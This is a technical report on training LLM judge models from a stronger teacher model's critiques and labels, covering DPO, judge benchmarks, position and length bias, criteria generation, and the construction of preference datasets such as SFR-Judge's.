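# Training a judge model on another model's critiques and labels, and building preference data with it

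## What is a judge model, and why train one on another model's evaluations?

A judge model is a language model that evaluates text written by other models. It receives a user's query, one or more responses and instructions for evaluating them. It returns a label, such as a score or a choice between two responses, and often a written critique explaining the label. Developers use judges to compare systems, filter data and decide which responses a new model should learn to prefer. Some developers prompt a strong general-purpose model to act as the judge, while others train their own, usually a smaller model, on a strong model's evaluations.

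Training one's own judge involves three models. The teacher is a strong model that produces labels and critiques. The judge is the model trained on them. The policy is the model that will answer users (in reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions). The judge labels which of two responses is better, and the policy then trains on the resulting preferences.

### One query through the chain

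Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A recommends six minutes in boiling water, then cold water. Response B recommends twelve minutes, in three friendly paragraphs. A developer sends the query and both responses to the teacher, with an evaluation protocol that asks for a comparison of their correctness and helpfulness, reasons, and finally the letter of the better response. The teacher writes that six minutes is about right and cold water stops the cooking, whereas twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, so B fails the request despite its pleasant tone, and it ends the evaluation with "A".

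That evaluation becomes one training sample for the judge. The sample's input is everything the teacher received, and its target output is everything the teacher wrote. If people have compared the two responses, their choice can serve as a reference label, which the developer treats as correct. If people had picked A and the teacher had picked B, the developer could discard the sample or keep it as an example of a bad evaluation.

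Once trained, the judge works without the teacher. The policy receives a new query, such as how to stop sliced apples from going brown, and writes two responses. One recommends lemon juice and the other leaving the slices by an open window. The judge writes a critique and picks the lemon juice. The developer stores the query and both responses, marked as better and worse, as a preference pair. Fine-tuning on many thousands of these pairs makes the policy more likely to write the kind of response the judge picks.

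Neither a person nor the teacher has looked at the apple responses. If the teacher tended to favour long answers and the judge does the same, the preference data will have that bias on every topic, and the policy will learn to write long answers.

### Notation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, write the evaluator's input as a triple and its output as a pair:

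$$x = (p, i, r), \qquad y = (c, j)$$

Here $p$ is the evaluation protocol, $i$ the task input (the question about the egg), $r$ the response or responses, $c$ the critique and $j$ the label. The protocol states the criteria and sets one of three tasks: rate a single response, compare two, or check whether a response meets a requirement. Some judges output only $j$. The symbol $j^\star$ denotes a reference label. Human-written critiques are expensive, so human-annotated datasets typically contain only $j^\star$, which is one reason developers use a teacher to write critiques.

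### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs. For each sample it raises the probability of the output $y$ given the input $x$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. A judge trained this way copies the teacher's evaluations. Every sample is something to copy, so the model never meets a bad output marked as bad.

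Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies the bad outputs too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to replace a two-step procedure. Developers used to train a reward model, which gives each response a number $r(x,y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that penalty has a known form:

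$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. But the standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

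$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log of the ratio of the output's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model, which is normally the same model before this training but after SFT. The better output is $y_w$, the worse one is $y_l$, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. When developers train the policy, $x$ is a user's query and the two outputs are responses. They can also train a judge with the same loss, using the full triple as $x$ and two evaluations as the outputs.

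A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its reference, and a large one keeps it close. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the probability of the better response by $e$ (about 2.7) and divides that of the worse response by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.5$ the loss drops to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.1$ it drops only to 0.60, so moving further can still reduce it a good deal. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained an existing judge further on a narrower kind of evaluation. Lower values of $\beta$ made the judge more specialised, while its general accuracy fell slowly.

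The gradient of the loss weights a pair more heavily the more strongly the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, favour the response marked as worse. When pairs are labelled correctly, this concentrates training on the policy's mistakes. But if the judge has labelled a pair the wrong way round, a policy that has come to favour the truly better response will be pushed especially strongly towards the worse one.

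### How judges are scored

For comparisons, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that the reference label marks as better. *RewardBench* (2024) is a widely used collection of such tests. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks for the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Many judges also show position bias, which means they change their label when the two responses swap places. Wang and colleagues ran most of their pairwise benchmarks in both orders and reported the better of the two runs, which somewhat inflates every judge's score.

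The usual measure for ratings is Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when the judge's scores increase linearly with the reference scores. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, report a correlation with human ratings of 0.897 for their judge, which they trained on GPT-4's evaluations, and 0.882 for GPT-4 itself. Correlation doesn't detect leniency, because adding a point to every score leaves it unchanged. It can also be high across a varied set of queries even if the judge is poor at ranking two responses to the same query, and preference pairs depend on that ranking.

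We shouldn't expect either number to reach 100%, because people disagree. In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators checked 200 sets of how-to instructions for errors that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority 83.0% of the time.

A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy either. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models for summarisation, each on AI labels generated with a different prompt. One matched human preferences on 77.9% of held-out pairs and the other on 74.2%, but human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate model, 59% to 41%.

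### Why train a judge, and why not

The oldest reason to use a model as a judge is the cost of human labels. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition November 2026), Lambert (2025) puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at under one cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data are the reverse. A large dataset partly averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones.

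The teacher model could label everything itself, so cheap AI labels alone don't justify training a judge. One traditional reason to train one is that commercial models are expensive in bulk. In 2023 Kim and colleagues estimated that evaluating sixteen models on 1,000 instances with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000, or about 12 cents an evaluation. That argument has weakened. Chang and colleagues paid around $15 for GPT-5 to evaluate 7,000 examples, roughly a fifth of a cent each. They still trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 73,000 GPT-5 annotations, because they wanted to run it repeatedly over large test sets and during reinforcement learning for three policies. The judge agreed with the human majority 80.5% of the time, against 83.0% for its teacher, a difference of five cases on 200 examples.

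Opacity remains a stronger reason to train a judge. A provider can change a commercial model without notice, and then nobody can repeat the earlier evaluations. *SLMJury* (2026) adds that sending inputs outside the user's network is a privacy risk and that calls to a remote model are slow. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for generated data dashboards, illustrates how little data and computing time it can take to replace a proprietary judge. Its final judge relied on repeated calls to a proprietary model, so the developers had a teacher model label 300 pairs and trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on 255 of them, each shown in both orders. Training took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

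Training a judge also gives control over the criteria. A publisher of children's books may care whether a child can read a response, which a general notion of "the better answer" does not capture. In early trials, Kim and colleagues found that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, handled custom rubrics worse than proprietary models did. They then trained their judge on a thousand different scoring rubrics so that users could supply their own.

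The argument against training a judge is that a developer with access to a strong model can prompt it to label the preference data directly, which removes a step that could introduce errors. Lambert concludes that training one's own judge is generally unnecessary because the leading models already get extensive training for judging, but he makes an exception for tasks that involve substantial private information. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges excelled on tests resembling their training data but could not replace GPT-4 in general.

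Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model in reinforcement learning and had a prompted model score each response from 1 to 10 during training. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time (56% after correction for length) over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from a same-sized model. One explanation Lee and colleagues offer is that a trained reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because it has seen only responses from the early policy.

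Trained evaluators can still outscore prompted general models on benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 84.1%, against 79.5% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini scored much higher on mathematics. Newer general models have since appeared, so the ranking is dated. This evidence suggests that training a judge makes most sense when the criteria are unusual, the data are private or the evaluations must be repeatable. For ordinary chat data, prompting a strong model is the obvious first thing to try.

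### Where the method came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the first large documented case. It describes a method that a team at Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answers against a written principle and revised them, and the team fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a principle. The team trained a preference model on these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

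In this report's terms, the model answering the multiple-choice questions was a teacher, and the preference model was a judge that outputs only a label. Bai and colleagues used the critiques only to improve responses, not to train the judge. They wanted supervision that could keep up as models improved, fewer evasive refusals, principles that people could read, and a way to change the objective without collecting new human labels. They called the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

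In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels for the same task, which the earlier work had not done. Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels the figures were 73% and 64%, and neither difference between the two kinds of label was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of responses harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels.

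Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a dataset that brought written critiques into the training data on a large scale. It starts with 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response, giving 255,864 responses in all. The pool included large and small models from the same families, so that a family's style would not reliably indicate quality.

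GPT-4 then evaluated the responses in two passes. In one, it considered all four responses to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of each score and giving a rationale. In the other, it acted as a tutor and critiqued a single response, suggesting improvements and giving an overall score.

The team turned the scores into 340,025 preference pairs and used them to train a reward model called UltraRM. They used the critiques to train a second model, UltraCM, to write critiques. When the team replaced the four separate scores with the overall score, UltraRM's accuracy on one human-labelled test set, WebGPT, fell from 65.2% to 62.0%, while its accuracy on the other three barely changed. Either the finer criteria or seeing four responses side by side may have helped, but the experiment changed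 both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Cui and colleagues also had three students compare 400 pairs of responses. The students could declare a tie, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another.

UltraFeedback thus split the judge's work between one model for labels and another for critiques. Prometheus and Auto-J, two other judges from 2023 that learned from GPT-4's evaluations, gave both in a single output. By 2025, Wang and colleagues had trained a judge, SFR-Judge, on a teacher's critiques and labels, then used it to score new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a DPO pair for training a policy.

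## How is a model prompted to give a label and a critique?

Teachers and judges both receive a written prompt, which a developer's program fills in for each evaluation. Here is a short prompt for the question about sliced apples.

> You are an experienced cookery teacher. Compare the two answers below. Correctness matters most, then usefulness to a home cook. Give your reasons in two or three sentences, then write "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B" on the last line.
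>
> Question: How do I stop sliced apples from going brown?
>
> Answer A: Toss the slices in water with a spoonful of lemon juice.
>
> Answer B: Spread the slices out by an open window.

A good evaluator might reply:

> Apples brown when an enzyme in the cut flesh reacts with oxygen. Lemon juice slows the enzyme, so answer A works. Answer B leaves the slices in moving air, which does nothing to stop the browning.
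>
> Verdict: A

The prompt assigns the evaluator a role, states the task, lists the criteria in order of importance and specifies the output format. The query and the responses follow under their own headings so the evaluator can distinguish them from the instructions.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the critique can influence the label only if the critique comes first.

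The last line has a fixed wording so that a program can extract the label from each of thousands of outputs. To build Auto-J from GPT-4's evaluations, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, 2024) wrote rules to convert GPT-4's free-form comparisons into one layout and discarded those the rules could not convert.

A real template looks much the same. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called RISE-Judge on evaluations by GPT-4o. Their basic template tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It asks for a step-by-step analysis that locates each error, followed by a letter in double square brackets.

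In one training sample, the user wants the word "ravioli" in bold. Response A bolds it but also bolds "salad". Response B marks only "ravioli", using HTML tags. In its critique, GPT-4o checks both responses against five criteria, notes one fault in each, and picks B because it changed only what the user asked to change.

### Rating, comparing and checking

The three tasks differ in how many evaluations they require. Rating 16 responses to a query takes 16 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the developer shows each pair in both orders. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why judges that only compare are awkward to use in reinforcement learning, where each query may need scores for a group of responses.

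Evaluators agree fairly often on yes/no checks, such as whether a response stays under 200 words. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model gave the same pass or fail verdict on 9,159 of 9,874 checklist items, or 93%. But most items passed, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement at these pass rates. Qwen was also more lenient, passing 37% of the items that DeepSeek failed. On a subset of tasks, the two still ranked the tested systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A difference in strictness does little harm to a ranking, but it matters a lot when each verdict decides whether a response enters a dataset.

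A trained judge may also be poor at a task it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues gave yes/no checks to several judges trained only to rate or compare. Auto-J averaged 44% on two benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 did no better. Wang and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on all three tasks, scored 85%. The training tasks don't explain the whole gap, because a larger version of Prometheus 2 scored 78%.

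### Forms of label

UltraFeedback used a rating scale of 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues used 1 to 10. A scale of 0 to 9 is practical because every score is a single digit. Finer scales can separate more responses, but only if the evaluator can justify the distinctions. Hu and colleagues chose 0 to 10 in half-point steps, after early tests in which steps of a tenth often produced scores with little basis in the evidence.

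For comparisons, the developer has to decide whether to allow ties. People often choose them, as they did for 373 of the 1,392 pairs (27%) in Auto-J's test set. If the prompt permits only A or B, the evaluator must still pick a winner in such pairs, and the resulting preference data teaches the policy an arbitrary preference.

A model may rarely declare a tie even when the prompt allows it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they rated the same responses one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7, they gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

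A label can also show the strength of a preference. The prompt might offer options such as "A is much better" and "A is slightly better". Alternatively, the developer can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B just before it writes one. A response preferred with a probability of 0.95 has a much clearer advantage than one preferred with 0.55, although the printed label is the same.

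The same trick works for ratings, where it solves a common problem. A judge with five possible scores will give many responses a 4, and two responses with equal scores can't form a preference pair. The expected score uses the whole distribution:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s \, P(s \mid x)$$

Here $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge gives score $s$ to the input $x$. Suppose two responses have these distributions:

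| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Second response | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.60 |

For the first response, the sum is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.30. The judge would most likely print a 4 for both responses, but it gives 5 a higher probability than 3 for the first response and a lower one for the second, so the developer can now rank them.

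This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers. If the judge writes a critique first, the probabilities also depend on that critique, and another critique of the same response might have led to a different score. One remedy is to generate several evaluations and average their scores. Hu and colleagues averaged four evaluations from their own judge, which raised its mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 77.4% to 80.2%.

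### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate responses to 30 legal tasks. For some tasks, 51 practising lawyers scored the responses against rubrics (lists of criteria with points attached) that legal experts had written. For other tasks, the lawyers chose the better of two responses.

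The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task into a ranking of the three levels and measured its rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, even though the lawyers spent a median of less than two minutes on a comparison and almost five on a rubric score.

The difference is much smaller for individual judgements. A lawyer's choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the order implied by a lawyer's rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rest of the difference comes from pooling. Pooling many judgements that are each slightly better than chance gives the right order if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the rubric fails to capture the relevant differences. These rubrics often failed to capture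 them, and when the researchers compared two quality levels criterion by criterion, the responses received equal points about three-quarters of the time.

Models showed the same pattern: all eight in the study matched the intended order more often when comparing responses than when scoring them with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. GPT-5.4 reached a rank correlation of 0.421 with comparisons and −0.250 with rubrics, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order. This was partly because it deducted more penalty points from the better responses. Without the deductions, it scored excellent responses above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

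However, the better response was also longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so an evaluator that always chose the longer text would have looked almost perfect. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated weaker responses to be longer than the excellent ones, and the lawyers' preference for the excellent response dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance is associated with length. Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis takes more words.

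Tripathi and colleagues favor rating each response separately over comparing two responses directly. They recorded which chatbot response in each pair each of their four models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and the four models evaluated the responses again. The preference flipped to the rewritten response in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases where the models rated each response separately.

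A flip is not necessarily an error, because people may also prefer a confident tone. A second experiment therefore used formatting instructions that a program can verify. One response followed all three instructions and the other broke at least one. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions. The accuracy of ratings hardly changed.

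Comparisons can also contradict one another. A model may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found such a contradiction in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. Ratings always produce a consistent order, although that order may be wrong.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because comparisons seem to be more sensitive to differences of every kind, including those that don't matter. A rating that stays the same when the tone changes may also stay the same when the content improves slightly. So the high rate of identical scores in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment is partly a strength and partly a failure to detect small differences in quality. They used models from 2024 as evaluators and left for future work the effect of asking for an explanation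 first.

Comparison is the natural default for preference data, where the judge has to rank responses to the same query. Ratings become more attractive when each query has many responses, or when the responses differ mainly in style.

### Asking twice with the responses swapped

Comparisons also have position bias, meaning that the order of the two responses can affect which one the evaluator chooses. A developer can measure this without reference labels by swapping the responses and asking again. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the same response both times for 85.9% of pairs, Auto-J for 83.4%, ChatGPT for 62.5%, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 47.8%.

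Those are models from 2023, and stronger models tend to be more consistent. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges under several conditions. The judges ranked in much the same order on robustness to position as on the other measures of general capability, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.96. Judges that ranked higher on these measures tended to rank lower on noticing omissions, so a judge that passes the swap test may still overlook what a response leaves out.

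Telling the model to ignore the order of the responses is not enough. The RISE-Judge template includes this instruction, but Yu and colleagues still had GPT-4o evaluate every pair twice, once in each order. They used an evaluation for SFT only if GPT-4o picked the correct response both times, and kept the remaining pairs as hard cases for DPO. A developer without reference labels can use a weaker rule and keep only the pairs on which the two answers agree, or average the probabilities from both runs. If response A wins with a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, a slight preference for A.

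Swapping the responses can also be used in training the judge. Li and colleagues added a second copy of each comparison to Auto-J's training data, with the responses in the other order and the names "Response 1" and "Response 2" exchanged in the evaluation, so that the better response appeared equally often in each position.

The same judge can have different published accuracies depending on how researchers treat the two runs. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a judge is right in both orders on 70, right in only one order on 20, and wrong in both on 10. Li and colleagues count a pair only if both answers are right, which gives 70%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the two runs, which gives 80%. Wang and colleagues report the better run, which gives between 80% and 90%.

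### Where the criteria come from

A prompt that lists only general virtues, such as helpfulness and accuracy, gives a model little guidance on what makes a good travel plan or a good proof. To address this, Li and colleagues manually defined 58 scenarios in 2023, such as planning, and wrote 332 criteria for them. A plan, for example, should have clear objectives and a timeline, propose feasible steps and cover all the essentials of the event. They used a classifier to assign each query to a scenario, then put the matching criteria in GPT-4's system message, the standing instructions that precede a query.

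The criteria worked for comparisons but made GPT-4's critiques of single responses worse, because GPT-4 kept too closely to the list. The team therefore collected one critique with the criteria and one without, then asked GPT-4 to merge them. The critique written with the criteria was longer and more systematic. The other was shorter but included details that the list did not cover.

Li and colleagues removed the criteria from Auto-J's input during training because early versions that received them often just paraphrased them. A judge trained only on GPT-4's finished evaluations had to learn the criteria from those examples. This makes Auto-J less flexible, since it wasn't trained to follow a list of criteria from the user, as Prometheus was. On the test set with ties, Auto-J agreed with the human label in both response orders for 54.8% of pairs, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4, 42.7% for ChatGPT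 and about 11% expected from random guessing.

In more recent work, a model writes new criteria for every query. Hu and colleagues first tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-Max to rate responses in three ways: without explicit criteria, with criteria written separately for each response, and with one set of criteria written from the query alone and applied to all responses.

| Benchmark (responses per query) | No explicit criteria | Criteria for each response | One set for all responses |
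|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2) | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 (4) | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench (6) | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Scores are hard to compare when each response is judged by separate criteria. The advantage of shared criteria grows with the number of responses per query, but this is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only three benchmarks, which differ in many other ways. The gains are also modest.

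Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, to write the criteria before the evaluations. During reinforcement learning, a set of criteria earned a higher reward the more often it led the judge to score the dataset's preferred response higher. The judge could still adjust a score for something the criteria had missed. With about 5,700 training examples, CE-RM-4B reached 89.0% on RewardBench and 74.6% on RewardBench 2.

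In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model write the criteria after it has seen the responses. To create training data, they have a model analyse each response separately on the dimensions that matter for the query, such as logic or safety, and tie every finding to a passage in the text. A teacher then contrasts the analysis of the preferred response with that of the rejected one and writes a few criteria that explain the preference. The team keeps the criteria only if a model that applies them picks the preferred response. They then train a smaller model on 3,000 examples to write such criteria for new pairs.

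One test case asks for an executive summary of a company. The first response is a single complete sentence, and the second is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-line. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the report when it had no rules, citing its thoroughness. It chose the short response when given the generated rules, which required a complete summary with no unrequested headings or bullet points.

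Across three benchmarks, that Qwen3 model averaged 76.4% without rules, 79.0% with rules from a generator trained without the contrasting step, and 85.8% with the full method. The judge had no extra training with the full method, so the improvement came from the rules. When Liu and colleagues removed one or more criteria from each example in an older rubric dataset and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so the number of rules does not explain the improvement.

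The two approaches are largely compatible. CDRRM applies the same rules to both responses in a pair, so it avoids the shifting standards that Hu and colleagues warn about. But it needs new rules for every pair, so four responses to one query require six sets of rules. A model that has already read both responses may also write rules to suit the one it favours, much as a critique written to fit a known label may only rationalise that label. Criteria based on the query alone can't be tailored to a response in this way.

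### Varying the wording of the prompt

A judge that sees the same prompt in every training sample may come to depend on its exact wording. Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite their basic template, with instructions drawn at random:

| Part of the prompt | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Criteria | 75% unchanged, 15% more detailed, 5% more detailed with examples, 5% completely new |
| Layout of the criteria | 70% unchanged, 25% clearer Markdown formatting, 5% running text |
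| Output format | 85% unchanged, 10% JSON (a standard data format), 5% another format that a program can read |
| Language | 60% Chinese, 40% English |

GPT-4o also wrote a new role to match the criteria. If the draws were independent, only about 18% of the prompts were in English with the original criteria, layout and output format. Most samples keep the original criteria, so the judge still trains on them consistently, while the completely new sets require it to use the criteria in the prompt.

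The researchers tested the result by running RISE-Judge on RewardBench with three prompts: the benchmark's own English one, a brief Chinese one without criteria, and a detailed Chinese one similar to those in the training data. Accuracy varied little and was highest with the detailed Chinese prompt, at 92.7%. They did not train a comparison judge on a single fixed prompt, so the experiment can't establish how much of this stability is due to the rewriting. Wang and colleagues wrote a separate protocol by hand for each of their training datasets, and their judges' accuracy also varied little on unseen prompts.

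## How do those evaluations become training samples for the judge?

The simplest training sample copies one evaluation unchanged, with the triple $x = (p, i, r)$ as input and the teacher's $y = (c, j)$ as target. The SFT loss needs to cover only the evaluation, since the judge doesn't need to learn to write users' questions. A dataset built this way includes the teacher's mistakes.

When a reference label $j^\star$ exists, the developer can catch many of these mistakes. The teacher evaluates the same input several times at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero the evaluations would be practically identical. A program then compares each evaluation's label with $j^\star$. The developer uses the evaluations that match as targets for SFT or as the better outputs in DPO pairs, and discards the others or uses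 them as the worse outputs.

The program checks only the label. A comparison usually has two possible labels, so a teacher that guesses passes half the time, and the critiques it wrote for those guesses enter the training data. Suppose the teacher works out 70 of 100 comparisons properly and guesses the other 30. About 85 evaluations pass, of which 15 (18%) are lucky guesses. Yu and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring GPT-4o to choose the right response in both orders of presentation. Independent guesses pass that test a quarter of the time, which would reduce the share of lucky guesses in this example to about 10%. A teacher that always picks the first response never passes.

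### Where reference labels come from

For SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues collected 22 datasets, 17 labeled by people and five by models. They concentrated on responses written by models from 2023 or later. Where the original annotators' instructions were available, the team built them into the evaluation protocol. This matters because whether a label is correct depends on the criterion the annotators used. For example, a response they preferred for being more harmless may be the wrong choice under a protocol about helpfulness.

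Existing labels sometimes need converting. HelpSteer2, for example, gives each response five human ratings. In one experiment, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, combined them into a total, with weights recommended for that dataset, and treated the response with the higher total as better:

$$s = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence} + 0.55\,\text{complexity} - 0.4\,\text{verbosity}$$

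Under this formula, one point of correctness offsets two points of verbosity. When two responses have different strengths, the weights determine which one the judge learns to prefer, even though no annotator compared the two.

Yes/no labels can also become comparisons. Wang and colleagues did this to specialise SFR-Judge in checking answers against source documents. They took a dataset that labels responses as factual or not and paired factual with non-factual responses to the same query, which produced 12,500 training samples.

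When a question has a known answer, each response can be checked against it, so nobody has to compare the responses. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three open models write solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset, and ReClor, a test of logical reading. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong and paired right solutions with wrong ones for the rest, which left about 10,000 pairs. These labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, although a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

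### SFR-Judge: three kinds of pair from one set of evaluations

The teacher for SFR-Judge was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It evaluated every input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

Suppose the input is the egg question with its two responses, and the reference label is A. Of the 20 evaluations, 14 end in "A" and six in "B". Any of the 14 can be the better output $y_w$ and any of the six the worse output $y_l$, so there are 14 × 6 = 84 possible pairs. Using all 84 would repeat the same 20 texts many times. If the developer uses each evaluation only once, the input yields six pairs.

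Wang and colleagues built three kinds of pair from evaluations like these:

| Kind of pair | Input | Better output | Worse output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and label | Protocol, question, both responses | One of the 14 evaluations that end in "A" | One of the six that end in "B" |
| Label alone | The same, but the protocol asks only for a label | "A" | "B" |
| Reconstruction | Protocol, question, one of the 14 correct evaluations | The two original responses | A weaker model's attempt to reconstruct them |

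The label-only pairs address a weakness of the pairs that include critiques. A critique may run to 150 tokens, while the label is a single letter. DPO compares the probabilities of whole outputs, so most of the training signal applies to wording that has little to do with the choice. In label-only pairs, all of it applies to the letter. These pairs also train the judge to answer without a critique, which is useful when speed matters.

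In the reconstruction task, which Wang and colleagues call response deduction, the judge receives the teacher's remarks about six minutes, cold water and a hard yolk in three friendly paragraphs, and has to write the two responses that prompted them. This is meant to teach the judge what kind of content earns a given evaluation. For the worse output in each preference pair, the team used reconstructions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. They reasoned that a critique never preserves everything in a response, so a reconstruction from any model would be worse than the original. "Worse" here means only less faithful to the original, so a reconstruction that accidentally turned a bad answer into a decent one would still count as the worse output.

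The team then balanced the labels. If 60% of the better outputs ended in "A", the judge could reduce its loss by favouring "A" regardless of the responses' content. The final dataset held 680,000 pairs, of which 70% had critiques, 15% had labels alone and 15% were reconstructions.

An earlier experiment influenced how Wang and colleagues chose the worse evaluations. They trained one 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs in which the 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote both evaluations, and another on pairs in which the smaller Llama model wrote the worse one. The first judge was 1.3 points more accurate on comparisons. It also kept its choice 86% of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 81% for the second. The team had expected a judge to learn more from pairs that are harder to tell apart. One likely reason for the gap is that two models write differently, so a judge can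 separate their evaluations by style without learning which reasoning is sound.

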